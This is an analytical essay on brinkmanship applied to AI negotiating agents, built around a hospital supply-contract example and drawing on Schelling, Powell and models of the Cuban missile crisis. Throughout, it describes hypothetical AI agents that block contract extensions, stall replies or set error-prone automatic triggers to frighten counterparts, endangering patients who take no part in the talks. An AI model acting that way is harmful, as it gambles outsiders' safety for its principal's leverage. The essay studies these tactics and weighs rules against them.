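# Should AI negotiating agents ever use deliberate risk as a bargaining tool?

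## Bargaining, threats and shared risk

Brinkmanship is the practice of deliberately raising the chance of a disaster that both sides want to avoid, to make the other side give way. The word became current in 1956, when the American politician Adlai Stevenson used it to criticize the foreign policy of Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, and most of the theory grew out of Cold War nuclear stand-offs. Unions and employers also use the tactic as a strike deadline approaches, as do litigants when a trial could ruin them both. An AI agent that negotiates for a person or a firm could use it too. Whether it ever should is harder to say, because the same pressure that wins a concession sometimes brings on the disaster.

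Suppose a company supplies a hospital group with surgical materials, and the contract is about to run out. Each firm has left the renewal to an AI agent, here meaning a program built on a language model that exchanges offers under its firm's instructions and can take some steps unaided, such as releasing a delivery or placing an order. The agents disagree about the price. Meanwhile stocks are running down, and each day without a signature raises the chance of an interruption in supply. If that happened, the supplier would lose revenue and a customer's trust, and the hospitals would have to cancel operations, so patients would suffer. The agents could keep deliveries going for a few weeks by extending the old contract while they talk, but either one could block the extension to frighten the other side. That would be brinkmanship. It creates a shared risk, meaning a chance of harm to both the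 party that creates it and the other party.

The firm for which an agent negotiates is its principal. The patients are outsiders, people who take no part in the negotiation but whom the disaster would hurt. The interruption counts as a disaster because both firms would rather accept the other's price than go through it. The disaster can be much worse than the disagreement outcome, which is what each side gets if the talks end without a deal. If the hospital group has time to switch to another supplier, and the old supplier has time to find other buyers, the talks can fail without any ward running short, though the gauze may cost more. The disaster happens when the talks go on so long that the firms no longer have time to make these arrangements.

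### Threats, warnings and promises

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (first published in 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) used the word "threat" more narrowly than people do in ordinary speech. A speaker makes a threat by declaring that, if the other side refuses, he will do something he would plainly prefer not to do when the time came. Schelling suggested the word "warning" for cases where the speaker would have good reason to act anyway. A householder who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, since he would want to call them. If he says that he will shoot, he is probably making a threat.

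The supplier's agent gives a warning when it tells the hospital group that another buyer has offered more for the same stock and will get it on Friday. If that is true, the hospital group benefits from knowing it. The agent makes a threat if it instead says it will stop all deliveries on Friday, at ruinous cost to its own principal.

A promise is, roughly, a commitment that the other side welcomes, though Schelling thought it more exact to call it one that the other side can enforce or release as it chooses. A threat is useless without a promise to withhold the punishment if the other side complies. As Myerson (2018) pointed out in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, nobody changes course to escape a punishment that will come whatever they do. Schelling gave the example of a government hunting spies, which cannot bring them out of hiding by vowing relentless pursuit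 unless it also promises immunity to those who come forward. Similarly, the hospital group has no reason to accept a higher price under pressure if it expects the supplier's agent to hold up deliveries again next month.

A threat is credible if the other side has reason to believe the threatener would carry it out. Suppose the supplier's agent threatens to stop deliveries unless the hospital group signs, and the hospital group's agent refuses. Stopping deliveries would then only hurt the supplier, so the supplier's agent, if it serves its principal, will continue them. The hospital group's agent can work this out in advance and ignore the threat. The worse the disaster would be for both sides, the less believable the threat to cause it.

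Schelling argued that a threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the other side, as long as the other side believes it. If the driver of a new car threatens to ram an old one, the old car's owner will get out of the way if he believes the threat, even though the new car would cost more to repair. The threatener can make the threat believable by giving up the option of backing down, like a driver who speeds up until he can no longer stop, leaving the other driver the last chance to avoid a collision. Or he can hand the matter over to an agent whose pay depends on carrying out the threat and who bears none of the other losses. Schelling was writing about human agents, but an AI agent with rigid instructions might fit that description rather well.

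If a negotiator commits to certain disaster unless the other side complies, the other side may misread the message, or believe it but be unable to comply in time. Both sides then get the outcome neither wanted. If threats always worked, their size would not matter, because nobody would ever have to carry one out. As Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) explain in *We haven’t got but one more day*, threats do fail, so a sensible threatener wants the smallest one that will work. The threatener cannot shrink the disaster itself, but can make the threat smaller by threatening only a chance of it.

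### The threat that leaves something to chance

Schelling's solution, published in 1960, was "the threat that leaves something to chance". Saying that one *may* carry out a threat normally weakens it, because it admits that one can still back down and probably will. But the uncertainty does no damage if it comes from accident, confusion, third parties, or machinery that nobody fully understands. The threatener then never has to choose disaster, only to start a process that might get out of hand and that the other side can end by giving way.

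Schelling gives the everyday example of two people in a rowing boat. If one says, "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both," the other won't believe it. Rocking the boat so that it might tip over is more persuasive, but the person must actually put the boat in danger, not just talk about doing so.

Another of Schelling's examples shows why the risk has to come in degrees. A hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver, and the driver floors the accelerator, threatening to kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The hitchhiker needs a few seconds to understand and comply, and the driver shares the risk during that time, so it must be low enough for him to bear. If the car were perfectly safe below sixty miles an hour and certain to crash at sixty, speeding would not work, because the hitchhiker would have nothing to fear below sixty and would know that the driver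 would never go that fast. The danger has to start at once and stay moderate, which is why Schelling held that in cases of this kind threatening a small probability of disaster is better than threatening certain disaster.

Schelling illustrated this in *Arms and Influence* (1966) with two climbers tied together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, because the rope would pull both of them over. If the edge were sharp, the ground firm, and neither climber ever got dizzy, standing close to the edge would frighten nobody. But with loose stones and gusts of wind, a climber who moves down towards the edge makes it more likely that he will slip despite his best efforts and drag the other with him. The other may give in to get him back up. Schelling therefore pictured the brink as a slope that gets steeper, where nobody on it quite knows the odds of slipping.

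Blocking the extension of the supply contract is a step down that slope. The supplier's agent lets the old contract lapse, after which a late lorry or a bad week in the operating theatres could leave the hospitals short of materials. It does not have to threaten to cut them off deliberately, which the other agent could safely discount. Dixit and colleagues stress that the risk must be high enough to sway the other side but low enough for the threatener to tolerate. They call the tactic "a deliberate and controlled loss of control" and describe it as tricky to achieve, which seems to understate the difficulty.

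The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the standard example of deliberate risk in bargaining. The Soviet Union had begun secretly installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, within range of Washington. President Kennedy could not credibly threaten to start a nuclear war over them. On 22 October he announced a naval "quarantine" of the island, which was unlikely to cause a war by itself but put armed ships with nervous crews in each other's way. The leaders then lost control of events. An American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and a Soviet missile shot down another U-2 over Cuba after a local commander read his orders more broadly than Moscow intended. Near the quarantine line, officers on a Soviet submarine considered firing a nuclear torpedo that the Americans did not know was on board. Kennedy put the chance of war at 20 per cent on the day the quarantine took effect, and others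 say he later put it at between one in three and even. On 28 October the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles, after Kennedy had offered a pledge not to invade Cuba and, privately, the later withdrawal of American missiles from Turkey.

The Cuban missile crisis was a mixed success for the method. The risk did put pressure on Khrushchev, but it grew in ways that neither leader chose, and participants disagreed widely about how large it was. Daniel Ellsberg, then a junior adviser in Washington, put the odds of war between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. Dixit and colleagues report that he later accepted the much higher estimates of his seniors, who knew better how far control had slipped. The promise not to attack if Moscow conceded was also open to doubt, since General Curtis LeMay of the US Air Force wanted to attack Cuba even after the Soviet concession.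 If Moscow had concluded that Kennedy could not restrain such men, it would have had little reason to concede.

Pauly and McDermott, in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), raise the deeper objection that Schelling's account discounts human choice. They argue that when a plane goes down, a leader still has to decide whether to start a nuclear war, and a perfectly rational leader would always decide against it. On their view, the element of chance that makes brinkmanship effective comes largely from people, who may lash out from anger or humiliation, or misread what an adversary meant. That seems right for nuclear war, where somebody must give the order, but it applies less well to the hospitals. Once stocks are low enough, supplies can be interrupted without anyone ordering it, and an agent that meant only to apply pressure may be unable to get materials to the wards in time.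 Where a decision does remain, much depends on how the agents respond to a scare, which researchers have begun to explore in experiments with AI models.

### The game of Chicken and what it leaves out

Game theorists usually introduce all this with Chicken, named after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Dixit and colleagues write the payoffs with three letters. W is the value of winning, L the cost of losing and C the cost of the crash, with C larger than L. Applied to the supply contract, with the supplier's payoff first in each cell, the game looks like this:

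| | Hospital group's agent gives way | Hospital group's agent holds out |
|---|---|---|
| **Supplier's agent gives way** | 0, 0 | −L, W |
| **Supplier's agent holds out** | W, −L | −C, −C |

If the supplier's agent is sure that the other will hold out, it should give way, because −L is better than −C. If it is sure that the other will give way, it should hold out and gain W. The same is true for the hospital group's agent. So there are two stable outcomes, one won by each side, and the table gives no reason to expect one over the other. In a third stable outcome, each side holds out with probability W/(W + C − L), so sometimes both hold out and disaster follows. The worse the disaster, the less often each side holds out. The table also shows why each agent would like to be the first to bind itself to holding out, and why the result is so bad if both do so at once.

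But it treats the contest as a single decision. Disaster is certain in the bottom right-hand cell, whereas in the contract talks another day of holding out usually passes without harm, and both agents can reconsider. The table also assumes that each side knows what the other stands to lose. The supplier's agent may not know whether the hospital group has a month's spare stock.

Dixit and colleagues rebuilt the game to restore both features. Their version of the Cuban crisis has thirteen steps, one for each day. If either side concedes, the game ends with the payoffs in the table. If neither does, disaster strikes with a probability that rises each day and reaches certainty on the last. If disaster does not strike, play continues the next day. Each side knows its own C but not the other's. Those who fear disaster most concede early, so each further day of defiance is evidence of a tougher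 opponent. A side whose C is smaller than L never concedes. With W and L set at 1, C anywhere up to 10, and a daily risk that starts at 1 per cent, the cumulative chance of disaster over the crisis was about 60 per cent.

The paper describes its inputs as informed guesses, and the final day's certainty is an assumption, based on the reasoning that an American invasion would have gone ahead. The figure is more useful for showing how fast modest daily risks add up than for measuring how close war came. The model also takes the daily risk as given, so each side can only stay in or concede. An agent that can block a contract extension has more power, because it can also raise the risk. How far it is worth going depends on each side's resolve, which is the highest chance of disaster a party would accept if running that risk were sure to win the dispute. Neither agent can directly observe the other's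 resolve.

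## How deliberate risk differs from other hard bargaining

The supplier's agent can press for a higher price in many ways that put nobody in danger. It can refuse to budge, talk to other buyers, or exaggerate how little it needs the deal. Anyone who wants to forbid or permit brinkmanship has to say where these tactics end and brinkmanship begins. A party to a negotiation practises brinkmanship when four things are true:

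1. It raises the chance of a disaster.
2. The disaster would hurt that party as well as the other side.
3. Once the process has started, the party does not fully control whether the disaster follows.
4. It does this to win a concession.

These conditions stay close to Schelling (1980), who defined brinkmanship as the "deliberate creation of a recognizable risk of war" that one does not completely control. Here the risk can be of any disaster. The word "recognizable" is unnecessary when the aim is a concession, because a danger that the other side cannot see wins nothing. Holding back from an action can also be a concession, since Schelling counted deterring an opponent's move as well as forcing a retreat. When an AI agent does the bargaining, the agent and its principal count as one party, because the principal loses if the wards run short, even though the agent does not.

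### What remains without each condition

An agent that doesn't actually increase the danger may only be bluffing. Suppose it tells the hospital group that its warehouse is nearly empty when it is full. The hospital group may pay more if it believes this, and otherwise deliveries continue as before. Talk alone puts nobody in danger, as in Schelling's example of the rowing boat.

Leaving for a better offer does not raise the risk either, provided both firms have time to make other arrangements. If the supplier leaves when the hospital group has no time to replace it, patients may well suffer, but a supplier with a better buyer will not. This is not brinkmanship, because the danger falls on only one side.

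Extortion also lacks the shared harm. If the supplier's agent obtained the hospital group's payroll records and threatened to publish them unless the price went up, publication would hurt only the hospital group, and the agent would decide whether it happened. The agent could make the harm as large as it liked. In brinkmanship, a party would suffer along with the other side, so it has to keep the risk at a level it can tolerate. This is almost the only built-in limit on brinkmanship, and it may be weaker for an AI agent whose instructions mention the price but not the cost of an interruption.

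If the agent keeps complete control, it can say that it may stop deliveries on Friday, but the hospital group has no more reason to believe this than to believe an outright threat to stop them. Schelling thought it made sense to keep an opponent guessing about events, but not about the threatener's own motives. His ideal device was a box with a roulette wheel inside. The wheel spins once a day, and the box starts a war if the wheel lands on the wrong number. The owner tells the other side the odds and cannot stop the box until the other side complies. The other side then has no reason to test the owner's nerve, because the owner has no decision left to make.

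Few real negotiators have such a box. The supplier's agent is blocking the contract extension but can sign it at any time, so it has not permanently given up control. It is still practising brinkmanship, because a lorry could break down tonight, before the agent changes course. Schelling preferred irreversible steps because, if either side can call a halt, each may wait for the other to do so, and the dispute becomes a war of nerves. But the third condition requires only that the party's control be incomplete, which also leaves room for the human choices that Pauly and McDermott emphasize.

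A party that creates risk without trying to win a concession is taking an ordinary risk. For example, a supplier that keeps little stock because warehouses are expensive endangers hospital wards, but it is not bargaining. People can be asked about their motives, but for an AI agent a more practical test is whether it would have taken the same step if the other side could not have responded. An agent that would cut its stocks only when the hospital group can see is applying pressure rather than saving money.

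### Commitments, strikes, deadlines and madmen

An irrevocable commitment gives up control without leaving anything to chance, so it differs from brinkmanship, although the two are easy to confuse. The supplier's agent might program the warehouse to lock for a month unless the hospital group signs by noon, with no way to override the lock. Deliveries then continue if the hospital group signs and are certain to stop if it refuses. In brinkmanship, the disaster can happen even while both sides are trying to avoid it. Lack of full control therefore has to mean that something other than the two sides' decisions about the deal could cause the disaster.

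Schelling used a small model to show why a threatener might prefer a chance of disaster to a certainty. For the supplier, let the higher price be worth 1, the old price 0 and the disaster −Y. For the hospital group, keeping the old price is worth 1, paying the higher one 0 and the disaster −X. The supplier's agent commits itself so that a refusal brings disaster with probability π. The hospital group does better to pay if

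0 > (1 − π) − πX, which means π > 1/(1 + X).

There is also a probability P that the threat fails whatever its size, perhaps because the message goes astray. The supplier's expected payoff from a threat large enough to work is then

(1 − P) − PπY.

The threat's value to the supplier falls as π rises, so the best threat is the smallest one that gives the hospital group a reason to pay. If X and Y are both 4 and P is 0.3, any threat above 20 per cent is enough. A 25 per cent threat is worth 0.4 to the supplier, while a 100 per cent threat is worth −0.5, which is worse than making no threat. Schelling acknowledged that treating P as fixed is a special assumption. If opponents vary by degrees in how much they fear the disaster, a bigger threat will work more often.

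In this example, the overall chance of disaster is 7.5 per cent with the partial threat and 30 per cent with the certain one. A rule that banned brinkmanship but allowed irrevocable commitments could therefore push an agent towards the more dangerous tactic. A risk limit, which forbids an agent to raise the chance of disaster above a stated level, would cover both tactics.

The same model can include the risk that disaster strikes before the other side can comply, as it might have for the driver with the hitchhiker. Schelling compared this to a watchdog that becomes more likely to bite innocent passers-by as it becomes more likely to bite intruders. If the chance of disaster despite compliance is aπ, and the threat otherwise always works, the threat is worth making only when π is below 1/(a(1 + Y)). If a is 1, a hospital group that agrees faces as much danger as one that refuses. With Y still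 at 4, the threat persuades only if π is above 20 per cent but is worthwhile only if π is below 20 per cent, so no threat is worth making.

Athenarium's *Brinkmanship and the manipulation of shared risk* gives strikes of increasing intensity as an example of brinkmanship, with the advantage going to the side that bears lower costs at each stage. Most strikes fit the term only loosely, because lost wages and output mount up day by day, and each side can stop when it has had enough and keep what is left. Schelling saw a likeness between the two, since a 1 per cent weekly risk of an enormous disaster is somewhat like steady weekly damage worth 1 per cent of it. But a party that runs the risk may lose everything in the first week. A strike becomes brinkmanship when, for example, it puts the firm's survival in doubt and the union uses that doubt to get its pay rise.

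Whether an expiring final offer is a deliberate risk depends on what happens after it expires. A price that is good until Friday endangers nobody if the hospital group merely has to pay more or shop around on Saturday. But the supplier's agent is using deliberate risk if it picks Friday because stocks will be nearly gone by then and an interruption would hurt both firms. An agent can also delay without a deadline, by replying slowly. This only makes the hospital group wait while its shelves are full, but raises the chance of an interruption once they are nearly empty. An agent that stalls at that point to make the hospital group nervous is practising brinkmanship.

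The Cuban missile crisis shows that a shared risk can exist without a deadline. Dixit and colleagues point out that Kennedy's televised demand of 22 October set no firm deadline, so the Soviets could stall. The quarantine still created danger. Kennedy waited until the following Saturday to demand an answer within 12 to 24 hours.

President Richard Nixon's "madman theory" was an attempt to gain the benefits of losing control by pretending to have lost it. During the Vietnam War, he wanted the North Vietnamese to believe that anger might drive him to use nuclear weapons. This kind of bluff misrepresents the threatener's state of mind and need not raise the danger. According to Pauly and McDermott, it failed because Hanoi saw Nixon as calculating and knew his troops were already leaving. Even if Hanoi had believed him, it might not have given way, since there is little point in conceding to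 someone too unpredictable to be relied on to stop afterward.

But Nixon went beyond posing and came much nearer to brinkmanship in October 1969, when the United States sent eighteen B-52 bombers armed with thermonuclear weapons towards Soviet airspace. Untrained crews loaded the aircraft at one base, and two bombers flew so close together that an official report later called the operation unsafe. An AI agent is only posing if it tells its counterpart that its software is unstable. If its operator really made it erratic, so that it might cancel deliveries at random, it would resemble Schelling's box.

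### Hard cases

An agent that lets a hospital's stock run down as a deadline nears is practising brinkmanship if it does so for leverage. Suppose the expiring contract lets the supplier's agent choose delivery dates within a range, and in the last month it picks the latest date every time. This doesn't breach the contract, but it leaves the shelves emptier than they would otherwise be, and the supplier could lose a customer. The outcome now depends on whether the lorries arrive on time and how busy the operating theatres are. If a cotton shortage had caused the same delays, the hospital would be in the same danger, but it wouldn't be brinkmanship because the agent wouldn't have created the danger for leverage.

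An automated car that edges into a junction to make others brake and give it the right of way is also using deliberate risk, on a small scale. A collision would hurt its own passengers, and once its bonnet is in the lane, avoiding one depends on another driver's attention and brakes. A car that creeps forward only to see past a parked van is not using risk to bargain, because it is not seeking a concession. Nor is a car that stops across the road in plain view while the other driver is still far away, because that driver has an easy choice, as in Schelling's example of blocking a road with one's own car. The difference between this and deliberate risk may be only a second or two of braking time, which makes it hard to draft a rule.

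Automatic retaliation would be a pure commitment if it always worked as intended. *Credible Commitments* explains that a deterrent threat can be a trip wire, which leaves the next move to the opponent with no time limit, so automatic retaliation can stay in place indefinitely. Suppose the supplier's agent sets a program to halt all deliveries for a month if the hospital group withholds a payment. The program cannot distinguish a withheld payment from one delayed by a bank, so deliveries might stop even though the hospital group has complied. An agent that knows this and relies on the fear it causes is practising brinkmanship. Hardly any trigger is perfect, so using most real systems of this kind is probably brinkmanship, as long as the retaliation would also hurt the side that set it up.

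An agent that merely declines to lower an existing risk is not practising brinkmanship. If a flood has closed the usual road, the supplier's agent could send the goods by a longer route at its own expense. If it waits instead, the danger is no greater than the flood made it. But whether an agent has raised a risk depends on what the parties normally do. Suppose the supplier has always rerouted its lorries in bad weather and stops during the price talks to put pressure on the hospital group. The agent has then raised the risk by withdrawing a safeguard. Likewise, blocking the contract extension is brinkmanship if the two firms ordinarily extend while they talk. Where they have no settled practice, raising a risk is hard to distinguish from failing to lower it, which is probably the definition's weakest point.

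An agent that raises the risk without noticing is not practising brinkmanship either, because it is not doing so to gain anything. It might take the full time allowed for each reply without having any information about stock levels. The hospital group would still feel the pressure. Schelling observed that a threat of this kind can exist even if the party making it doesn't realize it, and that a government that overlooks the risk may misjudge why its own tactics work. A principal might likewise credit its agent's good prices to patience. If the principal learns the real reason and keeps the agent's replies slow to get those prices, the pressure becomes deliberate.

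### Creating, exploiting and tolerating risk

Suppose a flu epidemic empties the hospitals' shelves halfway through the price talks. An agent that keeps negotiating as it would have anyway is tolerating the risk. An agent that holds out for a higher price because the epidemic has made the hospital group anxious is exploiting the risk. An agent that blocks the contract extension to make the group more anxious is creating further risk, and only this is brinkmanship.

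The thirteen-day model of the Cuban crisis omits the deliberate creation of risk, though Dixit and colleagues suggest that future work might give the players some control over the risk. Pauly and McDermott criticize the political scientist Robert Powell for the same omission, since the risk in his model grows simply because there is a crisis, although leaders can also choose to add to it. Kennedy did so with the quarantine. But General LeMay, without Kennedy's knowledge, also ordered nuclear bombers to fly far enough past their usual turnaround points for Soviet radar to detect them. Although Kennedy did not choose that risk, any fear it caused in Moscow helped him as long as he stood by his demand.

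A rule for agents has to specify whether it forbids creating, exploiting or tolerating risk. If it forbids only creating risk, the supplier's agent can still stand firm during the epidemic. A ban on exploiting risk would require the agent to ignore the epidemic when it sets its price, which is hard to check because the agent might hold out for the same price for other reasons. A ban on tolerating risk would force the agent to remove any danger that appeared or settle on almost any terms, so the other side could wait for a danger to arise. Creating risk is the most practical thing to forbid because it usually involves an identifiable step, such as blocking an extension or holding back a delivery. The rule should also list the safeguards that an agent may not withdraw during talks, since otherwise it could raise the risk just by ceasing to help.

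## How a contest of risk is won and lost

An agent that creates risk still has to decide how much to create. If the supplier's agent blocks the contract extension for a day, the hospital group may hardly notice, but if the block lasts three weeks, the wards may run short before anyone gives way. The political scientist Robert Powell began building models of this decision in the late 1980s. *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (Powell 2003) uses a simple one to study a confrontation between the United States and a small nuclear state. In that model, the danger grows as long as neither side gives way, and each side decides only when to stop.

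### Putting a number on resolve

A party can prevail, which is worth w to it, or give way, which costs it s, or suffer the disaster, which costs it d. (These are the W, L and C of the table for Chicken.) Suppose it could be certain of prevailing if it ran a risk r of disaster. It would escape the disaster with probability 1 − r and gain w, and otherwise it would lose d. Running the risk is therefore worth

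w(1 − r) − dr.

Giving way is worth −s, so the party will accept the risk if

w(1 − r) − dr ≥ −s.

Multiplying out the bracket gives

w − wr − dr ≥ −s.

Moving the terms in r to the right and s to the left gives

w + s ≥ r(w + d),

and dividing by w + d leaves

r ≤ (w + s)/(w + d).

The largest risk that satisfies this condition is the party's resolve:

R = (w + s)/(w + d).

A party's resolve is the gap between winning and losing the dispute, divided by the gap between winning and disaster.

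For the supply contract, all figures are in thousands of pounds, measured from the old price. The supplier wants a rise worth 20 to it, while the hospital group wants a cut that would cost the supplier 20. An interruption would cost the supplier 380, not counting any harm to patients. The supplier's resolve is then 40/400, or 10 per cent. The table shows what happens when one number changes and the others stay the same.

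| | w | s | d | Resolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20 | 20 | 380 | 10% |
| Prevailing is worth twice as much | 40 | 20 | 380 | 14.3% |
| Giving way costs twice as much | 20 | 40 | 380 | 15% |
| Disaster costs twice as much | 20 | 20 | 760 | 5.1% |
| Disaster costs half as much | 20 | 20 | 190 | 19% |

Adding 20 to the cost of giving way raises resolve slightly more than adding 20 to the prize, because a disaster would also destroy the prize. Under the same formula, a weak party can be hard to frighten. If the lower price would nearly bankrupt the supplier, so that s is 300, its resolve rises to 80 per cent. Powell similarly argues that the regime of a small nuclear state, when fighting to stay in power, will usually accept more risk than the United States would accept to remove it, however much weaker its army is.

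### An auction in which the bids are risks

Resolve is the most risk a party would accept for a sure win, but in a real dispute no party can secure a sure win by accepting a known risk. Each side has to set its limit without knowing the other's. Powell compares this to an auction in which each party's bid is the total chance of disaster it will accept before giving way. The higher bidder wins unless disaster comes first. The contest ends as soon as the lower bidder quits, so the risk both sides have run is the lower of the two bids.

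Economists would call a contest of risk a second-price all-pay auction. It is all-pay because the loser bears as much risk as the winner, whereas losers in an ordinary auction pay nothing. It is second-price because the runner-up's bid sets how much risk both sides bear.

Suppose the supplier's agent will let the risk reach 4 per cent, the hospital group's agent will let it reach only 2.5 per cent, and both firms have the payoffs in the starting case. The hospital group gives way at 2.5 per cent. In thirty-nine cases out of forty, nothing bad has happened by then and the supplier gets its price. In the other case, each firm loses 380. On average the supplier gains 10, half of what the price rise was worth, and the hospital group loses 29, compared with the 20 it would have lost by giving way on the first day.

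### Why there is sometimes no crisis at all

A party that is sure to lose such an auction should not bid. Suppose an interruption would cost the hospital group 780, which puts its resolve at 5 per cent, and both agents know this and know that the supplier's resolve is 10 per cent. If the hospital group's agent holds out until the risk reaches 3 per cent and then gives way, the group loses 42.8 on average. It would lose less by accepting the higher price at once. The agents don't need the exact figures, as long as both know which firm has more resolve. The supplier then gets its price without blocking anything, and a record of the talks would show no risk-taking.

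This settles which side will give way, which the table for Chicken left open, but only if both sides expect the more resolute one to hold out. If the supplier's agent became convinced that its counterpart would never move, it would do best to give way itself, despite having twice the resolve. So a program with a reputation for ignoring pressure might get its way even if its principal has little resolve.

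Crises come from doubt about who has more resolve. If each agent thinks its own side probably has more, each may hold out, expecting the other to give way. As in the thirteen-day model, each then learns from the other's defiance, until one decides the chance of winning no longer justifies the danger.

A side can draw the wrong lesson from its opponent's moderation and hold out for more. Dixit and colleagues recount that by 25 October 1962 the Soviet leadership had privately agreed to take its missiles out of Cuba in return for a promise not to invade, though it also planned to look for better terms. Washington did not know this. Khrushchev offered those terms the next day and then hardened his position. The US Navy's gentle treatment of civilian ships, and an American columnist's suggestion of a swap for the missiles in Turkey, seem to have encouraged him.

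In Powell's account, the risk is greatest when the two sides look roughly evenly matched. If one side looks very likely to be the weaker, it quits early and little risk builds up. A party also does better, on average, the more resolute its opponent believes it to be, because the opponent then bids less. Each side therefore has a reason to look tougher than it is, and if both succeed, they may end up looking evenly matched, where the risk is greatest.

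Anything that softens the disaster for one side can have the same effect. Powell's example was the missile defence system that President George W. Bush had ordered in December 2002. If a defence removes a share e of the cost of an attack, the United States behaves as though its resolve were

(w + s)/(w + (1 − e)d).

In the case Powell plots, the adversary is probably the more resolute side at first, so without defences the United States backs off early. Moderately good defences make the United States bold enough to press on, and it becomes less clear which side is more resolute. The chance of a nuclear weapon striking the United States rises, and falls again only when the defences are extremely good. This happens even if nobody overrates the defences, because the United States gains on average from being bolder, despite the extra danger. Similarly, a supplier that bought insurance covering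 half its losses from an interruption would have a resolve of 19 per cent instead of 10 (the fourth changed row of the resolve table above), and its agent would have reason to hold out longer.

### Why a party stops well short of its resolve

In Powell's illustrative case, each of two sides thinks there is a 50–50 chance that the other's resolve is 10 per cent or less. A side whose own resolve is 10 per cent would accept a risk that high, but it runs a risk of only about 1.5 per cent.

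Part of the answer is that the lower bidder sets the risk. For two sides with the same beliefs about each other, the bidding rule in Powell's appendix reduces to

bid = 1 − exp[−(R/(1 − R))^1.5 / 3τ],

where τ (tau) measures how tough each side thinks the other is, and is about 0.48 in this case. A party with 10 per cent resolve bids about 2.5 per cent. But half the time it meets an opponent who bids less and quits sooner, so the risk it actually runs averages 1.5 per cent. The bid climbs steeply with resolve, from 0.8 per cent for a party with 5 per cent resolve to 8.3 per cent for one with 20.

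That still leaves a gap between 2.5 and 10 per cent. Suppose the risk has reached 2.5 per cent and the supplier's agent is considering one more percentage point. If the hospital group doesn't give way, the supplier has added a 1 per cent chance of losing 380 instead of 20, which is an expected loss of 3.6. If the hospital group does give way, the supplier gains 40, the difference between losing the dispute and winning it. The extra point is worth risking only if it brings at least a 9 per cent chance of a concession.

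Concessions are easy to win at the start, because timid opponents are still dropping out. By the time the risk reaches 2.5 per cent, the chance that another percentage point will bring a concession has fallen to about 9 per cent, so the agent should stop. If the risk rose to 8.3 per cent, only opponents with more than 20 per cent resolve would be left, and another point would bring a concession only about 4 per cent of the time. An agent that treated its resolve as a target and held out to 10 per cent would be taking extra risk that usually gains nothing.

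Neither the 1.5 per cent nor the roughly 60 per cent chance of disaster in the thirteen-day model of the Cuban crisis is a measurement. Powell calls his parameter values suggestive, and he chose a particular family of probability distributions partly because it lets him write the bids down explicitly. The two figures are far apart partly because the players in Dixit and colleagues' model care far more about winning, relative to the disaster, than Powell's do. With their payoffs, Powell's formula gives a resolve of 18 per cent even for the side that fears disaster most, and 33 per cent for a side in the middle of their range. The danger in their model also rises in large daily steps until disaster is certain, so a player cannot stop at a risk of its own choosing. How dangerous brinkmanship appears in these models depends heavily on inputs that nobody has measured.

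### When the danger grows faster

In 1986 the economist Barry Nalebuff showed that, under certain conditions, an agent gains no leverage by making the danger grow faster. Both sides drop out sooner and end up running the same risk as before, because they care about how much risk they run, not how long they run it. Powell reports this result and relies on it.

Suppose the hospital group's agent will accept up to a 2.5 per cent risk of disaster. If the risk grows by half a point a day, the agent gives way after five days. If the supplier's agent empties the shelves five times as fast, the hospital group's agent gives way after one day. The supplier gets its answer earlier, but its own agent can't hold out for as many days either, and the winner and the chance of disaster stay the same.

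The conditions are strict, though:

- Each side decides only when to quit, and neither can speed the danger up or slow it down once the contest is under way.
- The payoffs stay the same throughout.
- Delay costs nothing in itself. If each day of talks cost the hospital group money, a slow contest would hurt it more than a fast one.
- Both sides know how the risk grows, and it grows smoothly enough for them to stop where they mean to. If a single missed delivery takes the risk from 1 per cent to 6 overnight, an agent that meant to stop at 2.5 has no chance to.

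Powell thought the first condition was the one most worth relaxing. He suggested that a party which expects to win the dispute at its present intensity would want to reduce the risk and rely on its advantage. For instance, the supplier's agent might extend the old contract if it knew that the hospital group had failed to find another supplier and would have to agree eventually.

### When extra risk weakens a threat

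In Powell's model the party with more resolve bids more and does better. Brenton Kenkel and Peter Schram proved in *Mechanism Design Goes to Nuclear War* (2024) that this holds in any "contest of nerves", whatever the order of moves and however much the players bluff, as long as their actions affect only the risk and the settlement. It can fail when the actions also bring direct losses that vary with the party's resolve.

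Their example has a defender who can answer a challenge with a mild step or a strong one. The mild step carries a 5 per cent risk of war and otherwise wins 40 per cent of what is in dispute. The strong step carries a 20 per cent risk and otherwise wins 75 per cent. These are the defender's expected payoffs, where the more resolved type is the one that would suffer less in a war:

| | Mild step | Strong step |
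|---|---|---|
| **Steps cost nothing:** less resolved | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| **Steps cost nothing:** more resolved | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| **Steps are costly:** less resolved | −0.085 | 0.04 |
| **Steps are costly:** more resolved | 0.275 | 0.18 |

When the steps themselves don't reduce a defender's payoff, the more resolved defender takes the riskier one. When they do, it takes the safer one, because the mild step lowers its payoff by only 0.1 and the strong step by 0.4. The less resolved defender loses 0.45 from the mild step and 0.5 from the strong one, so it has little reason to avoid the strong one. The two versions also use different losses from war. Something similar could happen in the supply dispute. A hospital group with a big warehouse has less to fear from an interruption and can also buy cheaply from other suppliers, so it may respond to pressure by quietly placing an order elsewhere, and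 its counterpart would be wrong to read that as weakness.

Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, went further and looked for cases where extra risk damages the side that relies on it. In this model a defender chooses how heavily to arm, a challenger decides whether to make a grab for some asset, and the defender then either fights or lets it go. Once fighting starts, neither can call it off. It ends in a conventional victory or in an accidental nuclear exchange, and the chance that it ends in the exchange is

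n / (n + α/[p(1 − p)]).

Here p is the defender's chance of winning the conventional fight, which depends on how heavily it has armed. The number n measures how prone the situation is to accidents, and α measures how quickly conventional fighting tends to settle the conflict. If n is 0.06 and α is 0.15, the chance of a nuclear exchange is about 9 per cent when the sides are evenly matched, but only 3.5 per cent when one side has a 90 per cent chance of winning. The chance is lower because Schram assumes that lopsided fights are short, which leaves less time for accidents.

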